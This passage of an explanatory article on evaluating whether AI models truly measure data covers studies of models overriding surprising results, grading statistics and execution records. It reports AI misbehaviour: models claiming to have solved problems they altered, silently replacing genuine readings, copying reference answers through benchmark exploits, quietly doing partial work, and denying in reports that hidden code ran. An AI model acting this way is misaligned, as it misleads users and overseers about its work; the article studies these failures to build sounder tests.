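*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* reports a similar result with contradictory engineering problems. One problem described a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull. The other data implied that the left end would lift by 3.49 mm, but a stated gauge reading showed it sinking by 2.84 mm, so the correct response was to reject the problem. Three recent models failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received between them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the contradiction, solved a corrected problem, and still reported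 the original as solved. Eight of the 11 dropped the gauge reading. A model that drops a genuine but surprising reading will fail a measurement task.

Models can also doubt that the whole situation is real. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept the date when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it offline, and accused him of trickery. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro treated real search results as satire, a simulation or a test. The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable, so suspicion doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

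### ClashEval and the effect of distance

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early experiment, measured how models' acceptance of a number changes as the number becomes less plausible. The researchers gave six models 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, multiplying doses, records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifting years by up to a century.

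In the first two columns of results, the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column shows the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Kept its wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
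| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% |

Models adopted the altered value less often the further it was from the correct one and the more confident they had been in their own answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and the subject.

The distance between a document's value and the model's own answer doesn't explain every case, though. Asked without a document for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It adopted 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 12 mg, which is closer. It also accepted 19.6 seconds as the record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require skating faster than sound. The dataset's own reference value, 49.45 seconds, is also impossible. It is therefore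 hard to predict from physics alone which values a model will accept.

In *ClashEval*, a model that rejected an altered dose behaved sensibly, because documents contain errors. In a measurement task, the model has less reason to doubt the number because it obtains the number itself. The wording of the request also matters, since GPT-4 adopted the document's value more often when told to follow the document strictly than when told to use its judgement.

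### Newer models and contradicting evidence

Several newer models nearly always accept a document that contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

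If the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. Well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its earlier answer in 84.6% of cases for obscure subjects and 53.8% for popular ones. Most of these answers were names rather than numbers, and the experiment did not vary their distance from the truth. Still, the result is a reason for designers not to ask a model for a prediction and a measurement in the same conversation.

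Models can also make the opposite error and give new results more weight than a rational agent would, as they did in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) when choosing which candidates to test next.

Some distrust of tools is reasonable in other settings. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) compared models' answers from memory with their answers using tools on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. In these conflicts, the answer with tools was right about half the time and the answer from memory about a fifth of the time. In a measurement task on newly generated data, however, an answer from memory can be right only by luck.

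### Plots that contradict expectations

bluffbench tests whether a model reports what a plot shows when the pattern is surprising. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, introduced it while building data-analysis agents at the software company Posit. The model writes code to plot some data, receives the image, and describes it.

In the first condition, the researchers secretly altered 11 famous datasets. One was `mtcars`, a standard teaching dataset in which cars with more horsepower travel fewer miles per gallon. They replaced each car's horsepower with the dataset's maximum horsepower minus the original value, which reversed the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still described miles per gallon as falling with horsepower.

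The second condition uses 13 invented datasets whose names suggest a relationship that the data doesn't have. In one, exam scores hardly depend on hours of study, except for a jump between 20 and 25 hours. A third condition uses neutral names, such as `x` and `y`, to test whether the models can read plots at all.

In November 2025, the three models scored below 10% on the altered famous datasets, 50% to 65% on the invented ones, and 67% to 85% with neutral names. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, Altman and Couch (2026) found neutral-name scores of 85% to 100% for a partly newer set of models, so poor vision could not explain the failures. They also had a second copy of the model describe the plot while ignoring the axis labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model usually doubted or ignored them. None of the remedies they tried helped with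 the famous datasets, but asking the model to describe only the visual pattern before interpreting it raised accuracy on the invented datasets to 92%.

*LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports that the best score on altered famous datasets then rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 33% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It reached 67% with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and 73% with Claude Fable 5 in June. Recent models all scored high in the other two conditions. Nearly all of Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter classified the request as biology and passed it to an older model, so 73% probably understates what Fable 5 can do.

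Couch and Altman expected a human analyst to score near 100%. They also warned that models might recognise the test, and that even the best models still missed surprising patterns in long, untidy sessions. A month later, Posit reported on a successor, bluffbench2, which places the plots in realistic sessions like these. Even so, plots that contradicted the models' expectations mostly no longer fooled them. The new test therefore uses subtle faults, such as a stuck sensor or a few filled-in values, and the best models found only 16% of them. They reliably reported more obvious versions of the faults, so Posit attributes the low scores to limited vision rather than disbelief.

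### Neutral names and unfamiliar data

Models can still disbelieve data in tasks where the expected answer is well known. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents multiple-choice questions about datasets of gene activity in single cells. They then edited the data to support a different option and confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance. Agents running three Claude models, including Opus 5.5, followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, the agents never mentioned a conflict.

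For ten of the questions, the researchers also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. Without the data, the models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With the original data, it hardly changed. The share of runs in which the models followed the edited data rose from 58% to 93%. By contrast, when the gene names were kept, the models followed edits that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often than edits in general, at 67%. Removing the names may have removed other clues too, but in these tasks it increased this share much more than making the edits less strange did.

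Names can also shift numerical estimates. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same numbers under different descriptions and tended to report larger estimates when the description matched what they already believed.

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) presents the same logical problems in different wordings. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 73% of them in formal notation and 60% in neutral biological language, but only 27% when the biological wording favoured another answer.

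Neutral names therefore make guesses less accurate and surprising results easier to accept. They don't remove every expectation, since Chauhan's agent chose the simple drag law even though the variables had neutral names. A designer should still state the units and define the quantity, because a solver needs both. In the earlier humidity task, the column could be called `reading`, with a note that values are percentages and zeros are sensor failures. The solver doesn't need the warehouse's location, and including it would only encourage guessing.

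Familiar datasets are best avoided, because a model may remember their contents and usual patterns, and altering them risks leaving traces of the original. While developing their test, Zhang and Li found that an agent had detected a swap by reading an old file name in the header of a compressed file. They then passed every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program before giving it to an agent.

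### Unusual but possible values

The exclusion zone limits how close a true value may come to the guesses. The plausibility limit does the opposite: it is the point beyond which a solver has good reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose the solver gives a probability ε to a fault in the file. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of the result *x* if the file is sound, and *g*(*x*) its density if the file is faulty. After seeing the result, the probability of a fault is

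$$P(\text{fault}\mid x)=\frac{\varepsilon\,g(x)}{\varepsilon\,g(x)+(1-\varepsilon)\,f(x)}$$

Suppose that in the review task ε is 2% and a faulty file is equally likely to give any accuracy from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the solver expects accuracies from sound files to follow the earlier normal distribution, with mean 0.87 and standard deviation 0.05. The probability of a fault is then below 1% for a result of 0.80, about 45% for 0.70, and over 99% for 0.63. Real expectations are probably less rigid, but the calculation shows that doubting a value of 0.63 can be reasonable.

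The designer can reduce that doubt by describing the process more broadly. If the task text truthfully says that accuracies in the test are spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.98, the probability that a result of 0.63 comes from a fault drops to 1.6%. Every model then knows the range, so the designer should collect guesses again and rely on the informed guesser's success rate, which is 5.1% with a tolerance of 0.02.

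The task should also ask about the file itself, not about the classifier's accuracy in general. A solver who suspects bad labels can still report that the output matches 63% of the labels in the file, but might adjust an estimate of general accuracy to correct for them.

Some values suggest a specific fault. A two-way classifier with an accuracy of 0.25 looks as if somebody swapped its labels, and a helpful model might report 0.75 instead. Keeping true values between 0.50 and 0.75 avoids this, but raises the success rate of the best fixed guess to 16% with a tolerance of 0.02. Narrowing the tolerance to 0.006 lowers it back to 4.8%. The designer can also keep the lower values and make their cause visible. In the earlier example of a file with many sarcastic reviews, the labels are correct, and a solver who reads some of the reviews can see why the classifier fails.

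Impossible values are never suitable, because a good solver may rightly refuse to answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set beam loads and disk speeds at known distances from the point of collapse or bursting. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 38 impossible designs in the main set. Opus 5 rejected 1 of the 20 beams and 9 of the 18 disks, although it calculated the limits accurately in separate questions. When asked only whether a new set of designs was feasible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible one. A model's response to an impossible value depends on the model and the question, as well as on how far the value is from the limit.

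Values just inside the limit caused much less trouble. Eleven of the 12 models rejected none of the 38 possible designs in the main set. Three of them also made no such error in a further set with designs only 0.01% below the limit. The models were calculating from stated numbers, but the result suggests that a task designer can use extreme values as long as the process could produce them.

### Matched typical and atypical items

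If a model fails on unusual values, matched items can help show whether the unusual value caused the failure. The designer uses the same script, task text and file size for both items in a pair and changes only the parameter that sets the true value, so that one item has a typical value and the other an atypical one. The model should see the items in separate conversations so that one answer cannot influence the other.

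The table shows expected scores for three hypothetical models. It assumes that a guess passes 30% of typical items and almost no atypical ones, and that neutral names remove all surprise.

| Model | Typical value, suggestive names | Atypical value, suggestive names | Atypical value, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always measures and reports the result | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always measures, but replaces 30% of surprising results | 100% | 70% | 100% |
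| Measures 70% of items and guesses the rest | 79% | 70% | 70% |

The second and third models get the same score on atypical items with suggestive names, so that score alone doesn't distinguish them. Scores on typical items do, but only if the band rejects most guesses. Items with neutral names distinguish them more clearly. Real models may both guess and override, so their results will be less clear-cut.

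The two items must also be equally hard to measure. One can check this by comparing models with humans, as in the altered-picture counting tests, or by reversing the expectation. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) reports that models read medical images of typical anatomy better than those of atypical anatomy, and that reversing the expectation reversed the gap. If the gap had arisen only because the atypical images were harder to read, it should have stayed the same.

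Detecting a small gap between typical and atypical items takes many pairs. If a model passes only the typical item in three of 30 pairs and never passes only the atypical one, chance alone would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time. If it passes only the typical item in six pairs instead of three, that probability falls to about 3%.

### Is this still a test of measurement?

Atypical values may test whether a model can resist its expectations instead of how well it measures. The first bluffbench results support this. The models read most plots with neutral names correctly, but a designer who saw only their scores on altered famous datasets would have concluded that they could hardly read plots.

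However, a test with only typical values measures neither ability, because a model can pass it by guessing, or by measuring and then replacing any surprising result with a usual one. The objection is a reason to report typical and atypical items separately, but not to drop the atypical ones.

How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. If the designer wants to find out whether a model can run a tool and read its output, they can use neutral names throughout, which give the model little reason to expect a particular value. But an analyst's data will usually have meaningful names, and the surprising results are often the most important, so a test of how well a model would do an analyst's job should include some atypical values under realistic names.

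## What a correct or incorrect number shows about whether the model measured

An evaluator who has only the final number must infer whether the model took the measurement. A pass is evidence that it did, because models that measure pass more often than models that guess. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of measurers divided by the pass rate of guessers.

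### One pass or one failure

The evaluator starts with the odds that the model measured and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{measured}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{guessed}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{measured})}{P(\text{guessed})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{measured})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{guessed})}$$

If 95% of measurers and 5% of guessers pass, the ratio is 19. An evaluator who thought measuring and guessing equally likely before the test should, after a pass, put the chance that the model measured at 19/20, or 95%. For a true value of 0.88, the chance of a lucky guess is 30.5%, as calculated earlier, so the ratio is only 3.1 and a pass raises the chance that the model measured from 50% to about 76%.

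A failure works the same way, using the two failure rates. The table assumes that 95% of measurers pass.

| Lucky-guess probability | Chance of measuring, before | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 30.5% | 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 5% | 97% | 99.8% | 63% |
| 30.5% | 97% | 99.0% | 70% |

The last two rows again describe the model that invents 3 answers in 100. Most of its failures (63%) are honest measurements that the grader rejected. If the band accepted 99% of honest answers instead of 95%, that share would fall to about 25%.

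A very small calculated probability of a lucky guess shouldn't be used to justify a huge ratio. The earlier figure of five in a million would give a ratio of 190,000, but the 1.5% upper limit from 200 collected guesses supports a ratio of only about 64.

### Combining several items

If items are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three passes with a ratio of 3.1 each give a combined ratio of about 30, somewhat more than one pass with a ratio of 19. If 95% of models that measure and 5% of models that guess pass each item, one pass and one failure cancel out.

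This multiplication compares a model that measured every item with one that guessed every item. A model may also measure nine items and guess the tenth. Passing nine items makes it more likely that the model measured the tenth, but can't establish that it did.

The items must be independent among measurers and, separately, among guessers. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* discusses this condition for repeated medical tests. Items from one generator can easily violate it. Suppose ten review files differ only in their seed, so their true values are all close to 0.88, and a guesser gives the same number for each file. If that number comes from the earlier normal distribution, the guesser passes all ten about 14% of the time. Multiplying ten separate probabilities of 30.5% would give seven in a million. Measurers pass all ten about 60% of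 the time, so the correct ratio is about 4, which makes ten passes on these files barely better evidence than one. Using the multiplied probability would give a ratio of about 86,000.

A model that measures can also make correlated errors. If it misreads an instruction at the start of a run, it may get every later item wrong. Multiplying the ratios for three such failures would give odds of 6,859 to 1 in favour of guessing, even though the model examined the data each time.

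Existing benchmarks show how much related items can overlap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a group of perfectly correlated questions counts as a single observation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of its score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation ρ between variants of one template was about 0.74. For estimating an average score, *m* problems from one source are worth

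$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so ten variants are worth about 1.3. Software tasks from the same code repository had a typical correlation of only 0.037, which makes ten of them worth about 7.5. These correlations concern success at solving problems, so a designer has to estimate the correlation between guesses separately.

Repeating the same item adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of one item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent judgments. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on coding tasks.

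The designer can reduce the overlap by using several generators with different ranges of true values and starting a fresh run for each item. Where some overlap remains, *Honey authenticity*, an article on forensic reports about food fraud, suggests the cautious rule of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. With enough data, the designer can instead grade whole sets of answers from known measurers and known guessers and compare how often each group produces the observed pattern of passes.

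### Where a wrong answer falls

Marking a wrong answer only as a fail loses the information in its value. The answer can be inside the exclusion zone, at the value that a known wrong method gives, or somewhere else.

An answer inside the exclusion zone, such as 0.87 when the true accuracy is 0.63, suggests that the model guessed. However, the model may have measured 0.63, rejected it as wrong and reported a more typical number. It may also have run the classifier on the wrong file, such as an ordinary set of reviews on which the accuracy is 0.87.

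A wrong method can also produce a value in the zone of likely guesses. If the true accuracy is 0.21 and the model mixes up the codes for positive and negative, it gets 0.79, which is in the zone from 0.77 to 0.97. A designer who wants to interpret wrong answers should therefore make the generator reject any item for which a known wrong method gives a value in the zone.

A wrong answer that matches the result of a known mistake suggests that the model examined the data and made that mistake. In the humidity task, the correct mean is 62.1, and a model that forgets to remove 100 failed readings gets 60.9. Suppose 4% of solvers who examine the file make this mistake, while 0.1% of guesses fall within 0.1 of 60.9. An answer of 60.9 is then 40 times as likely from a solver who examined the file as from one who guessed. This is stronger evidence that the model opened the file than a correct answer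 on an easily guessed item would be. A guess can still match the wrong value by chance, especially if it is a round number.

The list of wrong methods should include doing only part of the work. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce machine-learning experiments. Agents sometimes used less data or less training without saying so, and the code still ran and produced plausible numbers. A designer can, for example, calculate the mean of the first 1,000 rows in advance and recognise from its answer a model that stopped there.

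A wrong answer anywhere else is weak evidence by itself, because it could come from an unknown bug, a confusion of units, an unusual guess, or a random number. If several models give the same unexpected value, the designer should suspect an ambiguous instruction or a wrong method missing from the list. A shared guess is less likely, because most guesses would fall in the exclusion zone.

### Real numbers reported for the wrong thing

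A model can also report a number that its work did produce, but for a different quantity. In an October 2026 study of papers by AI research agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this was much more common than reporting a number with no source.

The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by comparing each with the files the agent left behind. One researcher labelled all of them, and a second independently labelled 48, agreeing on 94%. They could trace 158 numbers to the right result and classified 45 as settings or extraction errors, which left the 53 unsupported numbers described earlier. After correcting for how they had sampled the numbers, they found that 81% of the unsupported ones had a wrong source.

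Several kinds of mistake recurred. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another credited its proposed method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. The only match for a supposed multiplier of 1.57 was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Similar mistakes in a measurement task would make a model miss the band even though it invented nothing. For example, a model that runs the review classifier on both a practice file and the test file might report the practice result. If that result is 0.88, it falls in the exclusion zone and looks like a guess. Such mix-ups are probably rarer in a task that asks for one number than in a paper that reports hundreds. This study also covers only one benchmark.

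Searching the agent's files for the reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appeared somewhere in the files. A stricter program also compared the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files, and tested whether nearby numbers would match equally well. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But they could also trace more than half of those it did not approve, so a failed match is a reason to look more closely, not proof that the agent made the number up.

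### Correct answers without the intended work

The opposite problem is a correct number that the model reached in an unintended way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (August 2026), Ren, Zhai and colleagues studied science and mathematics problems that called for a derivation but that models solved by guessing, searching or trying candidates.

In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root to estimate their size, then tried primes near 200,162 until the product matched. The researchers counted this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, even though a matching product proves the answer is correct. In a clearer case of a shortcut, a model identified a chemical compound by recalling a candidate and checking one measurement, without ruling out alternatives.

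To find such shortcuts at scale, the researchers built an automated panel of three models that decided by majority vote, with no model judging its own solutions. Twenty-one experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions, one expert to each. The researchers used 180 of these to develop the panel and kept 120 for testing. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, missed 39% of the shortcuts they had identified, and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound.

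The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. On the two harder groups, the share of correct answers it flagged varied across eleven models, from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

The researchers call these rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But with the error rates above, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions used a shortcut, so some of the lower rates may be too high. However, the 2.2% rate for easy problems shows that the panel doesn't wrongly flag 17% of solutions everywhere.

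A further experiment supports the finding that shortcuts raise scores. The researchers told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest of four instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

Nobody could guess those six numbers, but that didn't prevent the search for primes, because the question contained everything needed to test candidates. A measurement task is safer in this respect because a model can't check a proposed accuracy without the data. It loses this protection if the grader gives feedback after each attempt, or if the true value is stored where the model can read it.

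A model can pass by reading 0.63 from a stored answer instead of running the classifier. If 95% of models that measure and all models that copy pass, the likelihood ratio between measuring and copying is 0.95, so a pass very slightly favours copying. If there was a 90% chance beforehand that the model would measure, a 5% chance that it would guess and a 5% chance that it would copy, and 5% of guesses pass, then the chance that a model that passed had measured is 94.2%. Making the answer impossible to guess would raise this only to 94.5%, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about copying.

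Agents do sometimes copy answers in benchmarks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs and found that many relied on exploits, most often unintended access to a reference solution. On one software benchmark, they confirmed exploits on 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed, 11% of those that Fable 5.1 passed and none of those that GPT-6 Astra passed. Test conditions varied between models, so these rates don't reflect the models' tendencies alone.

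### What execution records add

An execution record lists the commands an agent ran, the files it used and the output it received. It can reveal copying, and it can separate causes that lead to the same final number. Take the answer of 0.87 when the true value is 0.63:

| What the record contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No successful run of the classifier | The model guessed |
| A run on the right file that returned 0.63 | The model measured, then changed the number |
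| A run on another file that returned 0.87 | The model reported a result for the wrong file |

A model's own account is weak evidence of whether it measured. One model in Ren and colleagues' study claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The automated auditor accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran programs that could trigger code hidden in a planted file. In 3 of the 13 final reports that mentioned the security issue, the agent denied that the hidden code had run, although independent logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times.

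The software that carries out the tool calls should therefore write the record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed receipt for every call, with fingerprints of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. The system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and 87.6% of misstated counts. Basu inserted these errors into prepared answers, and errors that models make themselves may be harder to catch.

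Records can be incomplete too. *Hearsay* (2026) found misleading entries or omissions in 33 of 395 records written by agent software, most of them because one program had dropped some tool calls. The model may therefore have made a call that is missing from the record, and a separate log kept by the computer that runs the code is a useful check.

Even a complete record doesn't prove that the model used the output. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models a calculator that occasionally returned wrong results. All eight sometimes replaced a wrong result with another value without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the problem. Five of the models also did a chemistry task in which they had to look up values they couldn't work out themselves. They used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases the researchers could decide. The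 wrong values were mostly plausible, so these results don't show how models treat a surprising measurement.

An evaluator should compare the tool's output directly with the reported number where possible, because broader judgments about a record are less reliable. Adeniji and colleagues used an automatic rule to judge whether a model had re-checked a result, and it agreed only weakly with a human reviewer (kappa 0.29). Two people who labelled records without seeing the rule's output agreed with each other no better. Language models can help select records for people to read, as in the July 2026 transcript audit, but a person still has to check that the command used the whole file and calculated the quantity the task required.
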